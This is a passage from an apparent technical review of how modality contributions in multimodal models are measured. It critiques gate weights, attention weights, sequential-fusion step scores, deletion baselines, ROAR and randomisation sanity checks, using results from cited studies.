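If gate weights are poor attributions, one option is to use attributions as the weights instead. Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026), in *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, trained seven experts on text, voice and face: one for each modality, one for each pair and one for all three. For each case, they calculated SHAP values, which are Shapley values for an expert's individual input features. They took the absolute values, reduced them to one number per expert, and converted the seven numbers into weights with a softmax.

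The results depended on the reduction method. The table shows F1 for recognising seven emotions in conversations from the MELD dataset. A single model trained on all the features scored 0.596.

| Reduction | F1 | What the weights looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.567 | Nearly equal |
| Median | 0.568 | Nearly equal |
| Sum | 0.596 | Three-modality expert largest in every test case |

The three-modality expert has 2,048 features and the face expert has 512. Suppose, for example, that their absolute SHAP values add up to 6 and 2. The means are then about 0.003 and 0.004, so close that a softmax gives the two experts almost the same weight. If the softmax instead uses the sums, with the setting Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar chose for sums, the three-modality expert gets about 14 times the weight of the face expert.

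Neither version adapted much to the individual case. Most of the improvement came simply from including a three-modality expert. In the main set of runs, the three single-modality experts together scored 0.574, and adding the three-modality expert raised this to 0.601. The weights also didn't identify the important modality. Text accounted for nearly all of the performance, but the weight went to an expert that also used voice and face. A model with text alone scored 0.594, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the single model with all the features.

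Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar conclude that an attribution is "not automatically a reliable routing signal". Absolute SHAP values don't show whether a feature moved the output towards the right answer, so a confident expert can get a large weight when it is wrong.

### Reading gate weights as importance

Researchers still often treat the weights as modality contributions. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, write that their gate weights "determine each modality's contribution". Their model classifies the style of humour in video clips by adding up weighted scores from text, audio and video pathways. With all three modalities, its accuracy was 78.1%. They also built versions without each modality:

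| Modality | Average gate weight | Accuracy without the modality |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 65.9% |
| Video | 0.39 | 76.6% |
| Audio | 0.20 | 76.6% |

Text and video have almost the same weight, but leaving out the text lowers the score by 12 points, compared with 1.5 for leaving out the video. This is partly because the text pathway receives only text, while the video pathway also receives text and audio through attention. The video pathway's own predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a video-only model, so some of the weight on "video" probably reflects information from the other modalities.

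The weights were also unstable. When Kenneth and colleagues retrained the audio and video encoders to imitate the text model, the audio weight fell from 0.43 to 0.20 and the video weight rose from 0.14 to 0.39, even though audio alone remained far more accurate than video alone. Giving all three pathways equal weights left accuracy at 78.0%, and in their other tests it changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

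*Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval* (2026) likewise interprets its gates as modality preferences, such as favouring the image when the attribute is colour. This example is sensible, but a gate fixed at half image and half text performed almost as well as the learned gates.

Wang and Shang (2026), in *PQFA*, warn against using gate weights to judge which modality mattered. Their model predicts a film's genres from its plot and poster, and on average its gate gives slightly more weight to the image side. Yet emptying the plot for 90% of the test films reduced F1 from 68.3 to 37.0, while blanking the posters for 90% reduced it only to 64.2. Wang and Shang explain that the two sides exchange information through cross-attention before the gate. The "image" side may therefore contain much of the plot information, and the weights apply to two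 mixed streams, not to the original text and image.

Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026), in *GHiML*, also use a gate, in a model that classifies photographs with the help of captions from a vision-language model. But they measured the text's contribution by removing what the captions said about each photograph. For seafloor life, where a photograph can have several labels, F1 did not change, but a score for the whole set of predicted labels fell. They suggest that the text mainly affects how many labels the model predicts. On iNaturalist, a collection of land species with one label per photograph, F1 fell by 18.7%.

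A gate may not respond to the individual case. In *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2026) put the same gate into two kinds of network, nnU-Net and Mamba, that outline prostate tumours from three types of MRI scan. The average weights were similar in both, but individual patients' weights varied 11 times as much in Mamba as in nnU-Net. Replacing each patient's weights with the average from the training data made almost no difference to nnU-Net, but it made the outlines less accurate in all 15 Mamba models. In both networks, the anatomical scan got the largest weight, although the two diffusion scans normally carry most of the evidence of serious cancer.

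### The debate over attention weights

Researchers had a similar debate about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the attention weights of networks that read text often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They also kept each trained network fixed and searched for other attention weights, and often found very different ones that gave nearly the same prediction. In those cases, it is hard to defend the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

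Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a trained network would not necessarily produce weights that were found separately for each case. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, the alternative weights were less useful than the originals as a guide for a simpler model. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. But on some datasets, their proposed baseline of equal weights did about as well as learned weights, so attention could explain little about the predictions there.

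Many gates also perform little better than that baseline. The humour model and the fashion model performed almost as well with equal weights, so their learned weights cannot explain much of their performance. The Mamba gates are more likely to show which modality mattered, because replacing their weights harmed the predictions.

In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) cites both attention papers as evidence that attention can change without changing the prediction, although Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote theirs as a reply. He argues that "attention reflects alignment, not causal influence", and that the problem is worse with several modalities. In his example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and notes. Separate explanations highlight part of the lungs and some words, so a doctor may assume the model used both, even if the notes alone determined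 the answer. Attention maps don't measure how much each modality contributed overall. Agarwal proposes removing one modality and seeing what changes, including the explanation for the other modality.

### When does a weight equal a contribution?

Consider a model whose output is a sum, with fixed weights:

score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂

If s₁ depends only on the first modality, replacing that modality with a reference changes the score by exactly w₁(s₁ − s₁ʳᵉᶠ), whatever the second modality contains. This is both its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value. The weight w₁ alone gives the modality's share only if s₁ and s₂ differ from their references by the same amount. Reading a weight as a contribution therefore requires three conditions:

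- *The output is additive.* *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (2026) uses gate weights to analyse modality contributions, but another network mixes the weighted embeddings afterwards. That network could ignore an embedding with a large weight or amplify one with a small weight.
- *The inputs are separate.* Each term must depend on one modality only. I2MoE's experts fail this condition, as do the audio and video pathways in the humour model. A gate that computes its weights from all the inputs also breaks it, even if every expert reads a single modality.
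- *The scales are comparable.* A network can double an expert's scores and halve its weight without changing the output. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion* (2026) points out that a softmax gate may also favour a modality because its activations are large, even when its signal is noisy.

The late-fusion model of vital signs and notes comes close to meeting all three, since it adds standardised predictions with fixed weights. Even so, the notes' share of the score varied widely between patients. The weight can describe a typical patient, but explaining an individual prediction requires the whole term, which is the weight multiplied by the standardised prediction.

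*Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) comes fairly close with a gate that adapts to each case. Its model processes the modalities separately, puts their confidence signals on a common scale, and ends in a linear layer. But the gate takes the signals from all the modalities as input, so one modality can still change another's weight.

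Another approach is to train a gate's scores to match a measured effect. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) removes each modality during training, records how much the prediction loss rises, and trains a "value" score to match the increase. These scores have a clearer meaning than ordinary gate weights, but the final gate also learns from the prediction task, so its weights may differ from the scores. The scores also share a weakness with leave-one-out removal, since two modalities that duplicate each other could both score near zero.

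## Does adding modalities one at a time reveal each one's contribution?

Sequential fusion reads the modalities one after another and can make a prediction after each. The change in the prediction at each step appears to measure that modality's contribution directly, without the need to interpret weights or substitute anything for an absent input. *MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind as interpretable by design. The model extends MoDN, which was built to follow a medical consultation question by question (Trottet, Vogels and colleagues, 2023, *Modular Clinical Decision Support Networks (MoDN)*).

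### How the models work

MoDN keeps a state, a list of numbers that represents what it has read about the patient so far. The initial state s₀ is the same for everyone, and training sets its values. Each question has its own encoder, a small network that updates the state, and each diagnosis has its own decoder, a small network that turns the state into a probability:

sₜ = E(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

pₜ = D(sₜ)

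Here aₜ is the answer to the question at step t, E is that question's encoder, and D is the decoder for one diagnosis. The training loss adds up the prediction errors after every step, including step 0, so the initial prediction p₀ should settle near the diagnosis's frequency in the training data. A penalty discourages encoders from changing the state more than necessary.

Trottet and colleagues tested MoDN on 3,192 consultations with feverish children in Tanzania, using 33 clinical variables to predict eight diagnoses. MoDN's average F1 was 0.749, compared with 0.651 for logistic regression and 0.620 for an ordinary network that took all the answers at once. The other two models received average values in place of missing answers, which may explain some of the gap, rather than MoDN's taking answers one at a time.

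MultiModN has one encoder per modality instead of one per question. If a modality is missing, the model skips that encoder and leaves the state unchanged. Swamy and colleagues chose skipping partly to stop the model from using a modality's absence to predict the outcome.

Parallel fusion, the method used for comparison, joins all the embeddings end to end and passes the resulting list to a single decoder. It makes only one prediction, after processing all the inputs, and needs neutral values to fill in for an absent modality. The sequential and parallel models received the same embeddings, so the comparison isolates the fusion method.

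### Two explanations that can disagree

Swamy and colleagues derive two explanations from MultiModN. The *importance score* is the prediction after running one encoder alone on the initial state, minus the initial prediction. The *cumulative prediction* is the prediction recorded after each encoder is applied in turn.

The earlier example, with outputs of 0.30 for no input, 0.70 for text, 0.60 for the image and 0.80 for both, shows how these compare with other scores:

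| Score | Text | Image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cumulative steps, text first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative steps, image first | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The importance scores add up to 0.70, although the output rises by only 0.50, because both include the overlap between text and image. When modalities work only in combination, the scores add up to too little. In the exclusive-or task, both would be zero.

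Cumulative steps always add up to the total change, but the modality added first gets all the credit for the overlap. In this example, the order even determines which modality looks more important. The steps do work well for the narrower question of how much the X-ray changed the prediction, given what the notes had already supplied. A doctor who receives the notes first may want to know this.

### From steps to Shapley values

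Averaging the steps over every possible order gives the Shapley values, provided that the prediction after reading a set of modalities S depends only on which modalities are in S. Call that prediction v(S). The derivation has three steps:

1. In any one order, modality i changes the prediction by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is the set of modalities that came before it.
2. There are n! orders of n modalities. The members of S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the other modalities can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The same change therefore occurs in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders.
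3. Dividing that count by n! gives the weight that the Shapley formula puts on the change. The average change over all orders is therefore modality i's Shapley value.

With two modalities, the Shapley value is the average of the importance score and the leave-one-out score. For the text, that is (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30.

However, a sequential model can break the condition on v(S). Each encoder receives the current state, so reading the text and then the image may not give the same prediction as the reverse. Suppose the prediction ends at 0.80 when the model reads the text first and at 0.84 when it reads the image first. Averaged over the two orders, adding the text changes the prediction by 0.32 and adding the image changes it by 0.20. Averaging the two final predictions before calculating Shapley values gives 0.31 and 0.21 instead. The difference is small here, but it grows with the gap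 between the two final predictions.

In *Efficient Multimodal Inference through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion*, Mohapatra, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe SEMARC, a model that chooses which modality to read next for each case. For each set of modalities, they first find the share of orders in which the model's answer is correct, then use these shares to estimate how much another modality would add. This requires a prediction for every order of every set. Four modalities need 65 predictions per case and seven need 13,700, compared with 16 and 128 if order makes no difference.

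### Did training ever include an encoder running alone?

The published version of MultiModN fixes the order of its encoders "for simplicity", so users can skip encoders but not rearrange them. Shapley values can still be computed, because skipping encoders gives one prediction for each subset of the modalities, or 16 predictions for four modalities. But those predictions are only useful if the model works properly when it skips encoders.

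There is reason to doubt this for the model that Swamy and colleagues used to demonstrate the explanations. Training skips an encoder only when its modality is missing, and every patient in that experiment had all four modalities, so each encoder after the first was trained only on states that earlier modalities had already changed. The importance score, however, runs those later encoders directly on the initial state. Trottet and colleagues similarly warn that they cannot guarantee MoDN's performance if the questions come in a different order from the one in training.

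In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) developed FedMoDN, a version of MoDN that clinics train together without sharing patient data. They shuffle the order of the encoders at every training step. When they fixed the order instead, the model did just as well on the original test data, but its performance collapsed to below that of a conventional network when they hid 30% or more of the recorded variables. FedMoDN's encoders read single variables, not whole modalities, but an importance score is a more extreme test because it hides every input except one.

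MultiModN seems to have coped better, at least with images. Swamy (2025), in the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, gives its scores for two diagnoses, an enlarged heart and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the outline of the heart and central chest), with different inputs switched on:

| Inputs | Enlarged heart | Enlarged cardiomediastinum |
|---|---|---|
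| X-ray only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Text only | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Time series only | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| All except X-ray | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| All except text | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| All four | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The X-ray encoder alone performs as well as the whole model. If it came first in the order, it was also used this way in training. The low score for the time series could mean either that the data contain little information about these diagnoses or that their encoder works badly on the initial state.

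### What the hospital experiment showed

The explanations in *MultiModN* come from hospital records with four modalities: chest X-rays, time series of measurements, demographic data and notes on echocardiograms. Swamy and colleagues describe the data as 921 patients, but these may be 921 X-rays, because the full dataset has one entry per X-ray and often several per hospital stay. Each test set was a tenth of the data, or about 92 cases.

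Text was the most important modality according to importance scores calculated over a whole test set. In the accuracy results, however, the X-ray alone scores far higher than the text alone, and removing the text slightly raises the scores for both diagnoses. These increases are small enough to be chance, but nothing in these results suggests that the text mattered most.

Both findings can be true, because the importance score measures how much the output changes, not how accurate it is. The initial prediction was strongly positive for both diagnoses. A text encoder that lowered the probability for nearly everyone would get a large score even if it barely distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. If the average keeps the sign of each change, the X-ray's positive and negative effects on different patients could also have cancelled out.

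The cumulative predictions in the main experiment cover one randomly chosen patient, who had neither diagnosis. A second example follows one student on an online course, whose predicted chance of passing rose after the model read the exercise data and fell after it read the video data. These cases illustrate the output, but Swamy and colleagues did not check whether the steps agree with Shapley values or with the effect of removing a modality.

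The MultiModN paper argues that parallel fusion cannot explain each modality's contribution without additional, computationally intensive methods. But the paper also reports running the parallel model on every combination of the four modalities, filling in the absent ones, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from MultiModN's. Those runs would have been enough to calculate importance scores or exact Shapley values for the parallel model. Sequential fusion adds intermediate predictions that training directly optimises.

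### Is sequential fusion as accurate?

Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on ten tasks. Besides the hospital records, they used data on 5,611 students in an online course and on 1,866 weather stations. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first four tasks, where higher is better, and mean squared error for the rest, where lower is better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

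| Task | MultiModN | Parallel fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |
| Passing the course | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Dropping out | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.05 |
| Next week's performance | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Temperature in 24 hours | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Temperature in 72 hours | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
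| Temperature in 30 days | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Humidity | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Visibility | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |

The intervals overlap on every task, so the results give no clear evidence that sequential fusion is less accurate. They also don't show that the two methods are equally accurate. The intervals for dropping out, for example, are compatible with parallel fusion being several points better.

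Swamy and colleagues also tested a transformer that reads the modalities in parallel. They trained it on each task separately and on each dataset's tasks together, which gives 20 comparisons with MultiModN. They report that MultiModN won seven, lost two by 0.01, and had intervals that overlapped with the transformer's in the other 11. But the transformer's balanced accuracy on both hospital tasks was 0.50, the same as guessing, so beating it there is weak evidence for MultiModN.

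The count of two small losses is also hard to reconcile with the published errors. When trained on one task at a time, the transformer had an error of 0.00 on all three temperature tasks and 0.02 on visibility. MultiModN had errors of 0.03 on the temperature tasks and 0.10 on visibility, and the intervals don't overlap on any of the four tasks. Unless the two sets of errors were calculated differently, the transformer was clearly better at forecasting the weather.

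An outside test was less favourable to MultiModN. Mohapatra and colleagues compared it with SEMARC and with MBT, a transformer that fuses modalities in parallel through a small set of shared vectors. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible answers:

| Dataset | Task | MultiModN | MBT | SEMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Emotions | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MM-Fi | Actions | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
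| CMI | Behaviour from wrist sensors | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CZU-MHAD | Actions | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| EAV | Emotions | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| UTD-MHAD | Actions | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

MultiModN scored lower than MBT on five of the six datasets. But Mohapatra and colleagues were promoting a competing model, and MBT and MultiModN differ in more than when they fuse modalities. SEMARC is also sequential, and it scored highest of the three on every dataset, so the weakness probably lies in MultiModN's particular design.

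### Training for any order

SEMARC is trained on random sets of modalities in random orders, with its prediction corrected after every step. On IEMOCAP, training without random orders lowered macro-F1 by 3.7%. Training with random orders also made accuracy vary less when the same inputs were added in different orders.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if the model's average loss is ε above the lowest possible loss, predictions from two random orders differ by at most √(2ε) on average. For a yes-or-no prediction and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.20, so a risk of 40% in one order could be 60% in another. Guaranteeing an average difference below 0.02 would require ε to be under 0.0002. Better training should therefore reduce order dependence, but the lowest possible loss is unknown for real data, so the proof can't be used to calculate how much remains.

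The credit each modality gets depends on the order in which modalities are added, even when the final prediction is the same in every order. With all inputs available, SEMARC always reads the text first on IEMOCAP, so treating its steps as contributions would credit the text with all the information it shares with the other modalities. The model also stops early, reading about 48% of the available modalities on average across the six datasets. An unread modality has no step, even if it would have changed the prediction.

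Unlike MultiModN, FedMoDN scores a variable's importance by starting with all the variables and measuring how much the prediction changes when that one is removed. Shuffled training prepares the model for such removals. In the four-output example, this method gives 0.20 for text and 0.10 for the image, instead of 0.40 and 0.30. At one clinic, Trottet and colleagues found that it correctly identified haemoglobin as important for anaemia and the malaria test as important for malaria. The diagnoses came from a rule-based system that uses those same tests, so the right answers were known. But a leave-one-out score would miss two tests that duplicate each other.

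Order could matter more in a planned use of MoDN. *Measurement-Based Mental Health Care for Adolescents in Africa*, a study protocol, describes an adaptive test in which each answer updates the probability of a disorder. Adaptive tests choose later questions according to earlier answers. Two adolescents could therefore give the same answers and have the same final risk, but the share of that risk attributed to a symptom could differ because they were asked about it at different points.

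## How can a claimed contribution be tested?

Trottet and colleagues could check FedMoDN's importance scores because the diagnoses came from a known set of rules. For most models, there is no known correct answer to compare the scores with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew what mattered to a model, we would not need to estimate it.

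Many researchers look at a few explanations and judge whether they make sense. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for multimodal models that use attention, lists 47 uses of this qualitative judgement and 18 papers that measured faithfulness. Some of those 18 compared a model's written explanations with ones written by people, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

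### Deleting and restoring a modality

If the text contributed more than the image, deleting the text should change the output more. A researcher can check this by deleting each modality separately, or by starting with no inputs and restoring each one alone. The two methods can give different results. In the earlier four-output example, deleting the image changes the output by 0.10, while restoring it alone changes the output by 0.30. Neither matches the image's Shapley value of 0.20. Deletion can therefore show that a model depends on a modality, but it cannot confirm the modality's exact share.

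Removing one modality at a time can also miss a modality's contribution when another modality can replace it. *Malformer* (2026) presents a malware detector with text, graph, image and audio inputs. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and removing the graph lowered it by 3.3, but removing both lowered it by 19.4.

Many vision-language models accept a prompt with no image, so a test can delete the image without replacing it. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten of these models problems about the maximum flow through a network, each presented as both text and a picture, either of which was sufficient in principle. The text alone and the picture alone both led to the same answer as the two together in only 54.6% of cases. Because the two inputs held the same information, the differences came from how the models handled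 them.

### The off-distribution problem

When a model needs a substitute for a removed input, the substitute may be unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% risk of death. With a black image in place of the X-ray, it gives 90%. With X-rays from other patients, it gives 40% on average. The first test suggests that the X-ray lowered the predicted risk by 20 points, and the second that it raised it by 30.

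Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

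This distortion can also make the explanations unreliable. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made the results of LIME indistinguishable from random ones. LIME estimates the importance of parts of an input by hiding them. Vision transformers read an image as a list of patches, and leaving patches out of the list greatly reduced the problem.

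*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures missingness bias by how far a model's overall mix of predictions shifts when features are missing. Some shift is legitimate, since a model with no evidence should give everyone the most common diagnosis. A change in the average predicted risk is a better sign of bias, because losing information makes a well-calibrated model's individual risks less extreme but leaves their average the same.

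Each modality needs its own substitute, and the choices can affect one another. *DocXEval* (2026) tried combinations of substitutes in LayoutLMv3, which reads a document's text, its position and an image of the page. Performance generally fell least with an average image for the page and a special mask token for the text. A constant substitute contains nothing about the individual document, so any difference between two constants comes from how the model reacts to them. The substitute that lowers performance least may not be neutral, because it could push the model towards the most common answer.

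A conclusion can still hold when a different test changes the exact numbers. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) tested a way to keep contributions stable while a model learns new tasks. The method reduced the drift by 38% whether the test replaced a modality's embedding with zeros (from 0.464 to 0.288) or with an average embedding (from 0.493 to 0.307).

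### Real substitutes and training with gaps

A fixed substitute that looks empty to a person may still affect the model's prediction. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared eleven substitutes for image pixels and found that some were much further from real images than others. The classifier assigned some of the substitutes to a class with high confidence.

If a test replaces a patient's X-ray with X-rays from other patients, averaging over many of them makes the result depend less on the wrong evidence in any one. Averaging doesn't prevent impossible combinations, such as a man's X-ray with a note about a pregnancy.

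A generative model can create a substitute that fits the other inputs, but it may put back what the researcher removed. In an example from *Back to the Baseline*, two attribution methods chose very different pixels to delete, one apparently at random. The generative model filled the gaps with the same content each time, so both methods got the same score. Similarly, an X-ray generated from a patient's notes would contain whatever the notes imply about the lungs, so swapping it in would measure only what the real X-ray adds to the notes.

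Another solution is to train the model with parts of its input missing. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. The malware detector's training partly prepared it for missing inputs. The training used dropout, which randomly sets numbers inside a network to zero, and *Malformer* suggests that this helped the model ignore an image encoder whose output was all zeros. For text and graphs, the test used the same encoded empty string as the training.

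If a modality was often missing during training, deleting it shows how the model normally behaves without it. Hooman and colleagues trained their intensive-care model only on patients with all three inputs, so its loss of accuracy without X-rays may come partly from the missing information and partly from the unfamiliar input. Retraining the model with inputs randomly removed would reduce the effect of unfamiliarity, but the result would then apply to the retrained model, which might rely less on X-rays because it would have learned to predict without them.

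### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a test of attribution methods called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace a fixed percentage of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
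4. Measure the average accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

On three collections of photographs, rankings from simple gradients and two related methods were no better than random rankings. Two methods that combined rankings from several noisy copies of an image did far better.

ROAR corrects for unfamiliar inputs, but it measures what the data contain instead of what the original model used. In the duplicate task, the text and the image each contain the answer. If a model reads only the text, deleting the text reduces its accuracy from 1.0 to 0.5. A model retrained without the text can learn to read the image and score 1.0. Retraining therefore shows that the task can be solved without the text, even though the original model depended on it completely.

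The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to defend ROAR illustrate the same difference. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. When the other 12 were removed first, the trained model's performance dropped quickly, while retrained models did not get worse until informative features were removed too. All 16 features also contained a common noise signal, so a linear model could use the other 12 to subtract the noise from the four informative ones. The early drop, which Hooker and colleagues treat as an error of testing without retraining, therefore reflected the trained model's dependence on those 12 features. The retrained models could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

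Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR's result as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features.

The same distinction applies to a model's components. *RiVaT-Fuse* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) combines retinal photographs with patient records to grade diabetic eye disease. Simplifying the matrix that weights the image reduced the finished model's macro-F1 from 0.574 to 0.539. A model trained from the start with simpler matrices scored 0.528. The first result shows how much the finished model relied on the matrix, and the second shows how well another model could do without that design. Most versions were trained only once, so the gap between 0.539 and 0.528 means little.

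ROAR can also give a ranking a better score for reasons unrelated to any model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps of several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing pixels according to a blurred map tends to take out whole regions, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. Models retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, and 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

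Song and colleagues also prove that a ranking can score better after losing all its information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two features. A ranking that always puts the first feature on top gets the best possible score, even when the model uses the second. Likewise, a ranking that always puts the most informative modality on top would do well under ROAR, even if the model ignored that modality.

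### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the importance maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

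When the model's weights changed, maps from simple gradients changed too, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

After randomisation, the gradient times input map still showed the outline of a bird, and the sizes of its values were similar, but their signs no longer matched those in the original map. Modality shares based on absolute values can hide this change because they drop the signs.

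The result also depends on how researchers compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The choice of images matters too. Guided backpropagation passed the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which placed several objects in each image and made only one relevant to the label.

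*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls checks that randomize the model's weights necessary but not sufficient, since a method can react to the weights and still describe their effect wrongly. Failing such a check is therefore more informative than passing it. For example, if text's share of the contribution were 60% in both the trained model and one with random weights, that share might reflect the number or scale of the inputs.

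None of the studies in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* used randomisation tests. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a set of visual tools for inspecting models, is one multimodal method that has been tested this way, and it passed both the weight and label randomisation tests.

### Tasks with a known answer

A person can know which part of a photograph shows a bird without knowing whether the model used the bird or the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore argues that real data have no well-defined correct explanation, and uses artificial images where the relevant shape is known.

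Some artificial tests are too easy. Amit and colleagues checked their score on two independent random inputs, using rules such as X₁ + X₂, X₁ × X₂ and X₁ + 10X₂. The score was about 50/50 for the sum and the product, as expected. But the inputs are interchangeable in those two rules, so any score that treats the inputs alike would give 50/50, and only unequal rules such as X₁ + 10X₂ could reveal a mistake.

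The test by Hasić and colleagues with digits and text is harder to pass. They chose the digit in the image and the number in the text independently, so the text could not help a classifier trained to report the digit. That classifier was right 95.4% of the time, so the text can have had little effect on its answers. The classifier for the number in the text was right every time. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct modality first, on 100 inputs per classifier. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of features, and EAGLE searches for evidence that is sufficient or necessary for an answer.

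| Method | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Hasić and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |

A method that always picked the same modality would average 50% over the two classifiers. Gradient times input averages 53%, but it would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested only the image classifier. Because each classifier needs just one modality, the test can't show whether a method divides credit properly when both modalities matter.

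Hasić and colleagues also planted a dependence in real medical data. They trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and stamped a hospital marker on 6% of the images as a shortcut to "abnormal". Among marked cases, they tested only those where the classifier followed the marker despite contrary evidence. Their method gave the image an average share of 78% in these cases and 19% in cases without the marker. They also used each method's contributions to pick out the shortcut cases. Their method and InterSHAP both had an AUROC of 1.00, while MM-SHAP had 0.36, worse than guessing. Each group had at most ten cases.

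### Can people predict or debug the model?

Another possible test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, including its mistakes. Liang and colleagues showed people different parts of MultiViz and asked them to predict a model's output on 20 examples. Three people worked with each version.

| Task | Importance within each modality only | All of MultiViz |
|---|---|---|
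| Questions about images | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Film genres | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sentiment in video clips | 71.7% | 100% |

Showing people only the importance scores within each modality was much less useful than showing them the full set of tools, which also included interactions, internal features and other examples that activated the same features. For sentiment, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 100% when people saw those other examples, but the examples may have given away the answer. No group worked without any explanation, so the study cannot show how much the importance scores helped.

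MultiViz did lead researchers to a real bug. LXMERT was right on only 5.5% of the examples where either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". Three people examined the internal features most active on its errors and found that two of the top five concerned colour. Liang and colleagues then found that a popular version of the LXMERT software swapped the red and blue channels of its images. This is good evidence that the tools are useful, but the clue came from internal features. A correct modality share would have shown only that the model used the image.

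Success with users also doesn't establish faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed.

### Circular tests

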